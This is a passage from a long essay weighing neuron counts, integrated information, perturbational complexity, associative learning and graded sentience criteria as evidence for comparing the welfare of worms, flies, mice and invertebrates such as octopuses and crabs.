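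*A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has since changed this, using six sets of scans covering 1,046 people. Among the 399 who received laser pulses of the same strength, pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9, and people who reported more pain showed more activity in many pain-related regions. The highest correlations were around 0.4, so activity at even the most strongly correlated spot accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation in ratings. Reliably detecting half of these correlations took about 280 people, which suggests that Hoeppli and colleagues had too few.

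This is the best human evidence that pain rises with the quantity of brain activity, but it doesn't help much with weighing a fly against a mouse. The scanners measured changes in blood oxygen, which can increase when the same neurons fire faster. People also have roughly the same number of neurons as one another. And the researchers compared reactions to a single stimulus, not the worst pain each person could feel. Someone who finds a laser pulse unbearable may have the same welfare range as someone who barely notices it.

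### Relays and copies

Thought experiments can vary the number of neurons while holding everything else fixed, which brain scans cannot do. Shriver imagines a network of eight neurons, then replaces one direct connection with a chain of five more neurons, each of which fires whenever the one before it does. The larger network has 62.5 percent more neurons but still produces the same output for every input. If each neuron adds to a system's capacity for feeling, the larger network should also have 62.5 percent more moral weight, even though nobody could observe a difference, and Shriver finds this implausible.

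The usual reply is that evolution removes such waste. Neurons use a lot of energy, and developing brains prune the ones they don't need, so extra neurons in a real animal usually do something.

This reply supports the link between neurons and processing, but not between neurons and suffering. An elephant's extra neurons, for example, may control its trunk. Large brains also contain a lot of repetition, which makes their signals more precise. In another essay at Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that the number of neurons doesn't matter if a big brain uses many to send a signal that a small brain sends with one. And evolution doesn't prune software, so a programmer could add as many relays to an emulation as the computer's memory allows.

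A different thought experiment seems to favour counting neurons. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that if someone makes an exact copy of a brain in severe pain, there are then two pains. If there were only one, making the copy would do no harm. The one-pain view becomes even stranger if the universe is infinite, because every possible brain state would then probably already exist somewhere, and hurting someone could not add to the world's pain.

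Even if copying a brain doubles the pain, it doesn't follow that doubling the neurons does too. Bostrom's next example, a conscious computer made of copper wire, shows why. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet lengthwise through every wire and component, splitting the machine into two complete computers running the same program. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the sheet goes in, because each half could then respond to different inputs independently of the other.

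Now suppose that someone doubles each tiny component separately, and that the two signals rejoin before they reach the next component. This machine also has twice as many parts, but it still has only one mind, because a single component is much too simple to have an experience of its own. The number of parts is the same in both machines, and the difference lies in whether the duplicated parts can work independently. Bostrom's argument therefore agrees with Shriver's about the relay neurons, which do nothing independently. (Not everyone accepts this. Tomasik cites the writer Paul Almond, who thinks that redundancy does add to a mind's value.)

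Bostrom allows for fractional quantities of experience. If the insulation leaks, or if the components are unreliable, there might be 1.78 experiences or 0.85 of one. But these fractions reflect independence and reliability, so a larger brain would have a greater quantity of experience on this measure only if it contained separate systems that could each feel something.

### Smaller minds inside a large one

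Some people think that large brains contain conscious subsystems. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, sets out the argument for this view in order to assess it. The first premise is that some groups of neurons in a human brain would be conscious if they worked alone. The second is that such a group is still conscious when it belongs to a larger mind. If both premises are true, a human brain contains conscious minds besides the one that talks.

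The idea of minds within minds comes partly from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1978 Block imagined giving everyone in China a two-way radio and having each person play the part of a neuron, so that together they controlled an artificial body. If the whole system were conscious, it would be a mind made of people who were also conscious. Block used the example to argue against the theory of mind that implied the system would be conscious, but some philosophers accept that it would be.

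Because it involves such large numbers, the argument can matter even if it is unlikely to be true. If each group of 10,000 neurons, about as many as the smallest insects have, could be a conscious subsystem, a human brain would have room for 8.6 million of them. Fischer and colleagues consider someone who gives each step of the argument a 5 percent chance of being true, and the figure of 10,000 neurons another 5 percent. The chance that all of this is right is 1 in 8,000, yet the expected number of conscious subjects in a human brain is still 1,076, compared with one in the insect. If each chance is 20 percent instead, the expected number is about 68,800 for a human and 177 for a chicken, almost the same ratio as their neuron counts. No other argument leads so directly to a sliding scale with an exponent of about 1.

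Fischer and colleagues doubt the first step. Its supporters often appeal to theories such as global workspace theory, according to which a mental state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts its content widely. They reason that a small part of a brain also broadcasts signals among its own parts, so it may be conscious too. But researchers test these theories by asking people what they experienced, and they can't ask a part of a brain. The theories may correctly describe when a whole person is conscious without applying to parts of a brain.

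A piece of human brain the size of a fly's brain is also unlike a fly's brain in function. The fly's neurons evolved to keep a fly alive, while the piece evolved to do a small part of a larger job, such as detecting the edges of objects. It needn't match a fly's brain exactly to be conscious, but it would have to do whatever produces feeling. If that involves selective attention or weighing one need against another, a human brain is unlikely to do it thousands of times in parallel. Rethink Priorities' report on counting subjects gives low probabilities even for much better candidates. It gives at most a 10 percent chance that a person whose brain hemispheres surgeons have separated contains more than one subject, and at most a 2.5 percent chance that an octopus has one subject in its brain and eight in its arms.

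Even if the subsystems are conscious, they may not all suffer when the whole animal does. In an example whose figures he admits are contrived, Tomasik imagines a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at any ordinary moment. A punch in the face raises this to 200,000, so it adds 100,000 insects' worth of suffering, not a million. Since 100,000 is a million raised to the power of 5/6, the exponent for this injury would be 5/6 instead of 1.

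Anyone who still accepts the argument will probably also have to care more about tiny animals. If a theory implies that 10,000 neurons of human cortex are conscious, it probably implies that a mite is conscious too. Fischer and colleagues note that a person carries roughly two million mites, which together have about 1 percent as many neurons as the person's brain. Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism’s problem of evil?*, considers the even broader panpsychist view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. On this view, each of us seems to contain various conscious subjects, and Coleman asks whether their lives go well.

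### Pain as a quantity and pain as a role

Many of these disagreements come from different ideas about what pain is. Some people treat it as a physical quantity, like weight, so a large brain might produce more of it than a small one. Others define pain by its role in an animal's life, which is to seize attention, interrupt other activities and make the animal avoid the cause. On this view, how bad pain is depends on how completely it dominates the animal's attention and behavior, and it could dominate a fly's as completely as a person's.

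The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that the badness of pain depends on the role it plays, because it is otherwise hard to explain why the feelings that animals try to avoid are also the bad ones. Shiller is sceptical, though, that consciousness in general depends on its role. On this view, a small brain is a good reason to doubt that an animal feels anything, but a much weaker reason to think that its feelings are faint.

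Shriver's account of how neurons work fits this view. One input to a neuron may make it fire every time, while another raises the chance by only 10 percent. The same frantic escape could therefore depend on a few neurons with strong effects or thousands with weak ones. Every response also has a maximum, beyond which more firing doesn't change what the animal does. Increasing the pain past that point would have no obvious evolutionary benefit. Tatjana Višak, whom Shriver cites, makes a related argument about beetles. If feelings track how much a situation threatens an animal's chances of survival and reproduction, a beetle's worst situation threatens it as much as a human's worst situation threatens the human.

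People who treat pain as a quantity find it absurd that size should make no difference. If only functional role matters, a galaxy-sized human would have the same welfare as a human of ordinary size.

The giant's toothache might still be only one toothache. Tall people don't seem to suffer more than short ones. Tomasik likewise thinks that doubling the thickness of the wires in an electronic brain would make no difference to the mind running on it.

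A better objection is that an animal's response to damage can play the role of pain to varying degrees. A worm's recoil briefly takes over the whole worm, but it may do only a few of the things that pain does in a person. There is no agreed way to score a partial match.

### Whether simple minds might suffer more

Some arguments suggest that a small brain could suffer more than a large one. Tomasik describes Harry, a human exercising to music with a slightly sore knee, and Sam, a snail that has just received an electric shock. Each has 50 neurons signalling pain, but Harry also has 500 signalling pleasure, while Sam has only 5. Pain therefore makes up 9 percent of Harry's signals and 91 percent of Sam's. Harry barely notices his knee, but for Sam the shock is one of the worst things to have happened in a long time. If the share of these neurons that signal pain matters more than their number,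 Sam is suffering far more.

Carl Shulman, who has written about the value of different minds, objected that the strength of a feeling isn't purely relative. If someone turned all of Harry's feelings down to a tenth of their strength, Harry could still make most of the same choices, but would remember earlier feelings as stronger. Tomasik replied that the same would be true of Sam, and that each could compare their present feelings with their own past ones but not with the other's.

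The idea of relative strength becomes hard to believe in extreme cases. Computer processors contain a simple circuit called a branch predictor, which predicts which instructions will come next. Each prediction can only be right or wrong, so a wrong one is the worst thing that can happen to the circuit, but almost nobody would call this agony. Tomasik is undecided between weighting brains equally and weighting them by size, but thinks small brains deserve more weight per neuron than large ones.

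In 2025 the animal welfare researchers Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim distinguished the range of an animal's pain, meaning how intense it can get, from its resolution, meaning how finely the animal can tell one intensity from another. A ten-centimetre ruler marked in millimetres has as many divisions as a metre-long ruler marked in centimetres, though it is only a tenth as long.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim expect larger brains to have finer resolution, because more neurons can represent more distinct states. Finer resolution does not determine how wide the range of intensity is. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, whose unpublished draft Shriver describes, distinguishes compression, in which the extra levels fit between the existing extremes, from expansion, in which they push the extremes further apart. An animal with a larger brain could suffer more intensely only if expansion is right,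 and Shriver knows of no particular reason to prefer it to compression.

One troubling possibility is that insect pain has a wide range but coarse resolution, with only a few levels, the highest of which could be extreme. A fly has few choices to make beyond escaping, feeding and shifting its posture, so it may not need many levels. Alonso and Schuck-Paim take this possibility seriously but reject its most extreme form, in which an animal feels either nothing or the worst possible pain, because they think intense pain is demanding for a nervous system to produce. *When Feeling Is Worth It* adds that an animal can escape danger without intense feeling, or any feeling at all, so a simple animal may have little use for extreme pain.

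Most of the evidence that stronger pain involves more neural activity than weaker pain comes from vertebrates, so whether this holds for insects is still a guess. Nor does this evidence show how a fly's worst pain compares with a mouse's. Behavioural evidence has a similar limitation. An insect that responds in ten different ways to ten levels of heat can tell those levels apart, but nobody can infer from this how bad the hottest one feels.

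### A threshold in an unknown place

The argument for a threshold is much simpler. According to Shriver, pain seems to require at least some representation of the body, a way of registering intensity and a connection to behaviour. All of these take neurons, so pain must require some minimum number of them. The objection is that the capacities themselves are what matter, so it would be better to look for them directly. That is reasonable for a well-studied animal, but for one that nobody has tested, the neuron count may be the only evidence available.

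Nobody knows the minimum number of neurons needed for sentience. Suppose someone thinks it lies between 100 and 1 million, and considers each tenfold step in that range equally likely to contain it. The nematode, with 302 neurons, then has a 12 percent chance of reaching the minimum. The fruit fly has a 79 percent chance, the honeybee 98 percent, and the mouse is certain to reach it. The range is invented, and a minimum above 1 million would exclude the honeybee and every animal with fewer neurons. But with any such range, the probability of sentience rises gradually with neuron count, even if the threshold itself is sharp. Having enough neurons doesn't guarantee sentience, because they also need the right arrangement.

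The claim that the intensity of suffering rises continuously with neuron count needs stronger assumptions. Large brains would have to contain many minds that suffer along with the whole, or pain would have to grow like a physical quantity, or additional levels of feeling would have to push the extremes further apart. There is little evidence for any of these assumptions, and they imply different exponents for how suffering scales with neuron count. *On Moral Scaling Laws* considers whether experience depends on combinations of parts with different roles. With two kinds of part, a brain that has 500 times as many of each has 250,000 times as many combinations, so the exponent is 2. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, so its pain would count 250,000 times as much on this view, 500 times as much at an exponent of 1, and about 180 times as much at Tomasik's 5/6.

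With the invented threshold, by contrast, the mouse is only about 1.3 times as likely as the fly to have enough neurons for pain. A committee could reasonably start with the worm because its neuron count is very low, but would have no comparable reason to assume that a fly's pain, if the fly feels any, is a five-hundredth as bad as a mouse's.

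## Measuring complexity instead of size

A neuron count includes every neuron, even one that only relays a signal or helps control an elephant's trunk. Researchers have proposed several measures based on how neurons connect and act together. To rank animals by welfare risk, we need to know whether such a measure is evidence of whether an animal has experiences, how rich they are, or how unpleasant they can get. Researchers developed most of these measures to detect consciousness or explain intelligence, and hardly any to measure unpleasantness.

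### How much a brain can process

Information-processing capacity is the measure most similar to the neuron count. Dicke and Roth prefer it to brain size as a guide to intelligence. It depends on the number of neurons, how they are connected, and the delay at each synapse.

A small brain can work quickly partly because its signals travel short distances. At one metre per second, a signal crosses half a millimetre of fly brain in half a millisecond, but takes a tenth of a second to cross ten centimetres of human brain. Large brains partly compensate for the distance with thick, insulated fibres, which carry signals faster but take up more room.

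Small brains' faster use of energy also lets them fit more computation into each gram. *The Mechanisms of Insect Cognition* (Chittka, Giurfa and Riffell, 2019) lists tool use, face recognition, a sense of number and learning by watching others among insects' abilities. But Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven, in *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, the paper Shriver quotes on energy use, think that computing power depends primarily on the numbers of neurons and connections. For a fruit fly's brain to match a mouse's, each of its neurons would have to do about 500 times as much work as a mouse's neuron. A faster metabolism is unlikely to make up that difference, but it could more easily change the order of two animals with similar neuron counts, such as an ant and a fly.

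Nobody has a formula for combining these factors. Some invertebrate neurons don't send all-or-nothing pulses, so comparing pulse rates would underrate them. Evidence from humans is also mixed. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* reports that people with higher IQs have neurons with faster pulses and larger, more complex dendrites, the branches that receive signals, whereas *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* links higher intelligence to bigger brains with sparser dendritic branching.

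A reliable measure of processing capacity might indicate how detailed an animal's experiences are, if it has any, but not whether they are painful. Shriver suggests counting only the capacity of the systems relevant to welfare, but nobody knows which systems those are in a fly.

### Integrated information in a system of two units

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is a much more ambitious attempt to connect organisation with experience. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its parts affect one another in ways that cannot be reduced to what the parts do separately. Phi measures how far this is true. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives a recent version of the mathematics.

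The basic idea works with two units that are each either on or off. In the 2008 version of the theory, the calculation was roughly

phi = what the whole system's present state reveals about its past − what each unit's present state reveals about its own past

Suppose each unit keeps its state from one moment to the next. The pair's present state then gives two bits of information, one about each unit's earlier state. Each unit alone gives the bit about its own earlier state, so the pair gives no more information than the two units do separately, and phi is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0.

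Now suppose that each unit copies the other. The pair's present state still determines both earlier states, so the whole again carries two bits. But a single unit's present state gives no information about its own past, because that state was copied from the other unit. Phi is therefore 2 − (0 + 0) = 2.

Later versions use different formulas and give conflicting results even for systems this small. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) compares them with a new measure that counts only information that becomes available when several sources are combined. The scores below are averages over all states and cover only the half of the calculation that concerns the past. In the last system, one unit turns on if both units were on, and the other turns on if either was.

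| System | 2008 | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 | Griffith's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit keeps its own state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit copies the other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One "both" unit, one "either" unit | 0.877 | 1.623 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Griffith thinks the copying pair should score zero because its information never comes together anywhere. He would not expect a brain made of two identical hemispheres that only copied each other's states to have a single experience. The zeros for 2025 instead arise because that version gives zero to every deterministic system, meaning any system whose present state completely determines the next one.

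### Why nobody knows a brain's phi

The calculation quickly becomes impractical as units are added, because it has to consider every way of dividing the system and every group of units within it. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) describes software that does this, and reports a phi of 1.92 for a system of three logic gates. On a computer with 32 processor cores, a ring of three units took about a second, a ring of five took 16 seconds, and a ring of seven took two and three quarter hours. The practical limit was 10 to 12 units. The nematode's 302 neurons, even if treated as on-off switches, have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

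Faster computers wouldn't be enough to calculate phi for a brain. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that phi is not even well defined for one. The formulas require that the next state depend only on the present one, but in the usual models of the brain, earlier states matter too. The formulas also require units with a fixed number of states, whereas a neuron's voltage varies continuously. And someone has to choose what counts as a unit, which could be a molecule, a neuron or a whole region. Under the theory, the correct choice is the one that gives the highest phi, but nobody has worked out how to search through all the options.

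For these reasons, Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has computed phi for any real physical system. Published figures for brains are proxies, which share some of phi's properties but have no known margin of error. *Dynamical Complexity in the C.elegans Neural Network* (2015) discusses such proxies for the worm, and *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness* (2018) describes one for a human connectome simplified to 998 points. Changing one setting in a model can raise one proxy and lower another, so a ranking of species might depend on which proxy a researcher picked.

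### What order phi might give

In small random networks, phi tends to rise with size. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* reports an average phi of 0.015 for networks of three units and 0.386 for networks of six. But organisation can matter far more than size. The three gates with a phi of 1.92 score over a hundred times the average for random three-unit networks. A system in which signals travel only one way scores zero, however large it is. Supporters of the theory give a similar explanation for why the cerebellum seems to add so little to consciousness despite its many neurons.

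Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that a ring of simple gates can have a very high phi. Each gate turns on if an odd number of gates were on among itself and its two clockwise neighbours. With 20 gates, the ring has a phi of more than 26 million. With 40 gates, its phi has at least 47 digits. The ring also meets the theory's condition that the whole be more integrated than any of its parts. So on the 2023 mathematics, something much simpler than a worm can have an enormous phi. However, the ring is deterministic, and by Griffith's account of the 2025 version it would score zero.

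Barrett and colleagues deny that a high phi means a lot of consciousness. They discuss large grids of inactive gates, which also have an enormous phi but, on their reading of the theory, would experience only an empty space that never changes. They would describe experience with several quantities, including average phi, how much the contents vary over time, and how complex those contents are. By the same reasoning, the enormous phi of Mayeux's ring does not mean that it has a lot of consciousness, because the state for which Mayeux proved these values, with every gate on, never changes either.

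Phi is therefore a measure of the presence of experience, and perhaps, with additions, of its richness. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how the theory could capture the capacity for suffering. A committee could accept the whole theory and still not know whether a mouse's worst pain is worse than a fly's. (The theory also assigns phi to hardware, so a computer running an emulation need not have the same phi as the animal.)

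### Stimulating a brain and compressing the response

The perturbational complexity index grew out of the same theory, but doctors can measure it. They use it with brain-injured patients who may be conscious but unable to move or speak. The review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains that the method requires no task and bypasses damaged senses and muscles. These features also make it attractive for use in animals.

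*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the procedure. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and 62 electrodes on the scalp record brain activity for the next 300 milliseconds. Software estimates which parts of the cortex responded and when, then turns the result into a grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the pulse clearly caused activity. A compression program then shortens the grid by exploiting repeated patterns.

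In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response usually stays near the coil and looks much the same at every electrode. The grid is repetitive and compresses well, so the index is low. In a waking brain, the response spreads and different regions respond differently, so the grid is hard to compress and the index is high.

Researchers set the threshold by testing people who could report, either at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. According to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, scientists generally take a value below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested the method on 24 people with severe brain injuries. Of the 12 whose behaviour showed minimal signs of consciousness, 11 scored above the threshold, as did 4 of the 11 who showed no such signs. These four may have been conscious but unable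 to show it, or the test may have been wrong, and there was no independent way to find out.

The index has a longer record in people than any other measure here, but its use in animals is recent. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports its first direct use in living non-human animals. The researchers stimulated rats' brains with electrodes inside the skull and found that the index fell sharply under anaesthesia. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* applies a similar method to mice, and *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* applies the index to cortical neurons grown in a dish.

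These results don't rank species. The value depends on the kind of pulse and on the number and position of the electrodes, so 0.3 in a rat need not mean the same as 0.3 in a person. The threshold was set using people who could report whether they had been conscious, which rats, flies and cultured neurons cannot do. The index also indicates only whether experience is present, so a patient in agony and a patient enjoying music should both score well above 0.31.

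### Flies under anaesthesia

An insect can't report its experiences, but researchers can compare its brain activity with and without anaesthesia. Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) did this with 13 female fruit flies in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*. They glued each fly to a rod and inserted a 16-electrode probe through its eye. The probe recorded 15 signals from between the eye and the centre of the brain, each reflecting the combined activity of many neurons.

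The researchers recorded 18 seconds of activity while each fly breathed ordinary air and another 18 seconds after giving it 0.6 percent isoflurane, a common anaesthetic. The flies moved their legs and abdomens in response to air puffs before the anaesthetic but not under it, and they recovered when the gas stopped.

To make the calculation possible, the researchers reduced each signal to "on" when its voltage was above its median and "off" otherwise, then examined how the pattern at one moment predicted the pattern four milliseconds later. They did this for all 1,365 possible sets of four signals. Phi fell under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies. A set of 15 values describing how each group within the four signals contributed was even better than phi at telling an awake fly from an anaesthetised one.

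Some details fit poorly with the idea that the drop reflects a loss of integration. Anaesthetics disrupt communication over long distances, so the researchers expected the largest groups of signals to lose the most complexity, but single signals lost the most. Munoz, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, likewise found that even one signal from a fly's brain becomes less complex under isoflurane. Part of the drop may occur simply because anaesthetised brain tissue behaves more monotonously.

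The theory also predicts that phi peaks at the timescale of experience. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, looked for this peak in the same 13 flies, using two signals at a time. They found no peak in phi itself. The ratio of waking to anaesthetised phi did peak at about five milliseconds, but only with one of their two ways of processing the data.

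Studies of mammals have produced similar results and complications. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, calculated a phi proxy from brain scans of humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. It fell under every anaesthetic they tried except one combination of drugs in mice. In macaques, it rose again when electrical stimulation deep in the brain woke the animals while they were still receiving the anaesthetic. However, *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* reports that an older version of the proxy did not fall consistently when people lost consciousness, so the choice of proxy matters.

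*Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* (Onoda, 2026) measured integrated information (phi) in groups of four neurons recorded from 19 mice and 11 rats. Phi was lower in dreamless sleep than in waking. But neurons also fire less in dreamless sleep, and when Onoda removed spikes at random to equalise the firing rates, the difference disappeared in the mice. In the rats, it remained only at longer timescales, and below 100 milliseconds phi was higher in sleep than in waking.

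These experiments show that a fly's brain changes under anaesthesia in some of the ways a mammal's does. This modestly supports the idea that flies have experiences that anaesthesia takes away, though Leung and colleagues stress that they can't be sure flies are conscious. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, goes further and argues that no available empirical method can answer the question. The experiments can't be used to rank a fly against a mouse, because each study compares a brain with itself and the studies use different measurements. The fly values come from voltages four milliseconds apart, Onoda's from spikes grouped over tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and Luppi and colleagues' from pairs of brain regions in a scanner.

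### Insect brains and the vertebrate midbrain

Another approach is to look for a particular kind of organisation rather than calculate a number. In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have the kind that matters for consciousness. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* sets out their reasoning, which begins with the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that human consciousness depends on the midbrain, an ancient region beneath the cortex. On this view, the midbrain can support experience even in someone without a cortex.

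Merker gives a special role to a part of the midbrain called the superior colliculus. It combines information from several senses into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings, and uses the model to direct movement. Barron and Klein argue that the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, does the same job. If this job is enough for experience in vertebrates, it should also be enough in insects.

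The comparison between the two structures is stronger than the premise about vertebrates. Many neuroscientists think that human consciousness needs the cortex. If they are right, the superior colliculus works without producing experience, and its insect counterpart could too. Even if Merker is right that the midbrain can produce experience, a model of the body in space might not be what makes it conscious. A robot vacuum cleaner also combines data from several sensors, tracks its position on a map and steers accordingly, but few people think it has feelings.

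If the argument works, it shows that insects have experiences, but not that any of them are unpleasant, since an animal could have a point of view on its surroundings without minding what it finds there. The argument also ranks animals very differently from a neuron count. Heinze and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Insect Central Complex*, describe the central complex as conserved across insects, so ants, flies, bees and cockroaches all qualify, however many neurons they have. Barron and Klein exclude the nematode because they think it responds only to what it currently senses and has no model of its surroundings.

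### Open-ended learning

The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka look for a kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, instead of a brain structure. Many animals can learn that a buzzer means food, but an animal with unlimited associative learning can form a practically endless number of associations. It can learn about a new combination of sights and smells as a single thing, connect it with an event that comes after a delay, build on what it has learned, and change its mind about whether the thing is good or bad.

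Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call this ability a transition marker, a sign that a lineage has completed the evolutionary change from non-conscious to conscious life. They argue that learning in this way requires several capacities, including attention, memory, and the ability to combine features and assign value to them, which together resemble what consciousness does in people. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* places the change in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. An animal that lacks the marker might still be conscious, since the change could have started before this kind of learning was complete.

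One objection to using learning as a marker of consciousness is that learning can happen without awareness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, discusses experiments in which people learned to fear things shown to them too briefly to notice. Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that simple learning can be unconscious, so they require a more demanding kind. But the marker weakens as experiments show that people can learn more without awareness. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, point out that scientists still disagree about which combination of cognition and neural activity produces consciousness even in humans.

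Unlimited associative learning is more closely related to unpleasantness than the other measures are, because it requires an animal to treat some things as good and others as bad, and to revise those values. This is relevant to whether the animal has feelings with valence, but not to how intense they are.

Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute this kind of learning to most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives, but only a more limited kind to the nematode. Their proposal therefore puts the main boundary in roughly the same place as Barron and Klein's, between the worm and the insects. Both proposals support emulating a worm before a fly, but Barron and Klein's gives no reason to emulate a fly before a bee. The honeybee meets Ginsburg and Jablonka's criterion more clearly than the fly does, although this may partly be because scientists have spent over a century training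 bees.

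## Setting criteria for sentience and grading the evidence

A committee can also set aside brain size and complexity and look at how an animal responds to harm. But almost every animal responds in some way, and even a severed octopus arm, with no brain attached, pulls away from a pinch. A useful test for sentience must therefore be based on responses that a severed arm cannot produce.

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) tried to write such a test in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*. The UK government had asked them about two groups of invertebrates it was considering protecting under animal welfare law: cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

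They started from a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. Some of the old criteria were too narrow. One required receptors for opioids, but an invertebrate might regulate pain with other chemicals. Others were too easy to meet. One required only that an animal respond to harm in a way "functionally similar" to a human response, and because some human responses are reflexes, a reflex could satisfy it.

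### The eight criteria

The first four criteria on the new list concern the nervous system, and the other four concern behaviour.

1. The animal has nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damaging stimuli. This doesn't go beyond a reflex, since the severed arm has them too. Birch and colleagues include it only because nociceptors are the usual start of the pathway to pain.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses. A reflex can run through a local circuit that combines nothing.
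3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions, so an injury can affect more than the nearest muscles.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals made by the animal's own body change its response to harm, in the way one would expect if they relieved pain or distress.
5. The animal weighs harm against reward, for example by risking a worse sting for better food. A reflex that some other stimulus can switch off doesn't count, because even sea anemones have those.
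6. It guards, grooms or rubs an injury. It has to direct this at the right spot, which suggests that its brain represents where the damage is.
7. It learns to connect harm with something neutral, such as a place or a smell, or learns a new way to avoid harm. Becoming generally jumpier after an injury doesn't count, because jellyfish can do that without a brain.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller. It might dose itself, prefer the place where it received the drug, or give up food to get it.

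Birch and colleagues consider the eighth criterion especially compelling, but they don't treat any single criterion as proof. They checked the list against laboratory rats, which meet all eight criteria, and against jellyfish and sea anemones, which don't convincingly meet any.

### From confidence to a grade

For each criterion, the reviewers read the available studies and recorded how confident they were that the animal met it. Very high confidence meant no reasonable doubt remained. High confidence meant they were convinced despite some doubt, and medium confidence meant they had concerns about how reliable the evidence was. Low confidence meant there was little evidence either way. They then counted the criteria they had rated with high or very high confidence.

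| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | Very strong |
| 5 or 6 | Strong |
| 3 or 4 | Substantial |
| 2 | Some |
| 0 or 1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely |

The reviewers call this a rule of thumb. They considered weighting the criteria numerically, since some matter more than others, but decided the weights would be partly arbitrary. Octopuses and true crabs (the group that includes shore crabs) did best against the criteria.

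| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | High |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Connections between them | High | Low |
| 4. Response to drugs | High | Very high |
| 5. Trade-offs | Medium | Low |
| 6. Protecting an injury | Very high | Very high |
| 7. Associative learning | Very high | High |
| 8. Valuing a painkiller | High | Very low |
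| Criteria counted | 7 | 5 |
| Grade | Very strong | Strong |

### Octopuses

In one experiment, researchers crushed an arm of each of five octopuses with serrated forceps. Four shed the arm, and all five held the wound or stump in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Three later wrapped their other arms around the injury. Four octopuses that had received only a light touch did none of this.

The evidence on trade-offs was weaker because nobody had tested octopuses for them directly. The closest study used cuttlefish, which watched a film of prey while vibrations imitated an approaching predator. At one of the frequencies tested, hungry cuttlefish put up with stronger vibrations before they fled. They might have been weighing food against danger, but hunger might also have dulled their ability to detect the threat. Birch and colleagues suggest offering better food while keeping hunger and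 danger constant, so that dulled senses can't explain why an animal tolerates more danger.

For the eighth criterion, the octopus's grade depended on one study. The biologist Robyn Crook let small octopuses choose a favourite chamber, then injected some with dilute acetic acid and confined them in that chamber. She then gave them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in a different chamber. These octopuses came to avoid their old favourite and prefer the chamber where they got lidocaine. Octopuses injected with salt water instead of acid did not change their preference.

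In an update by the same team, *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues noticed that the experiment had no control group that received acid followed by salt water instead of lidocaine. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether the octopuses valued the relief or just avoided the place where they had been hurt. The team lowered its confidence to medium.

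Because of a missing control group, octopuses meet six criteria in the published version, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), and their evidence is rated strong instead of very strong. Cuttlefish, which met four in 2021, now also meet six, partly because of new experiments, one of which found that they groom the spot where acid has been injected.

Counting criteria can also make evidence look more independent than it is. In her foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wonders whether criteria 4 and 8 tend to go together, since both involve painkillers. The overlap is wider than that, because Birch and colleagues cite Crook's paper under criteria 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. A flaw in that paper could weaken the case on five of the eight criteria.

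### Crabs and the law

True crabs failed to reach the top grade mostly because no one had traced the nerves from their nociceptors to the integrative parts of their brains or tested whether an injured crab would seek out a painkiller.

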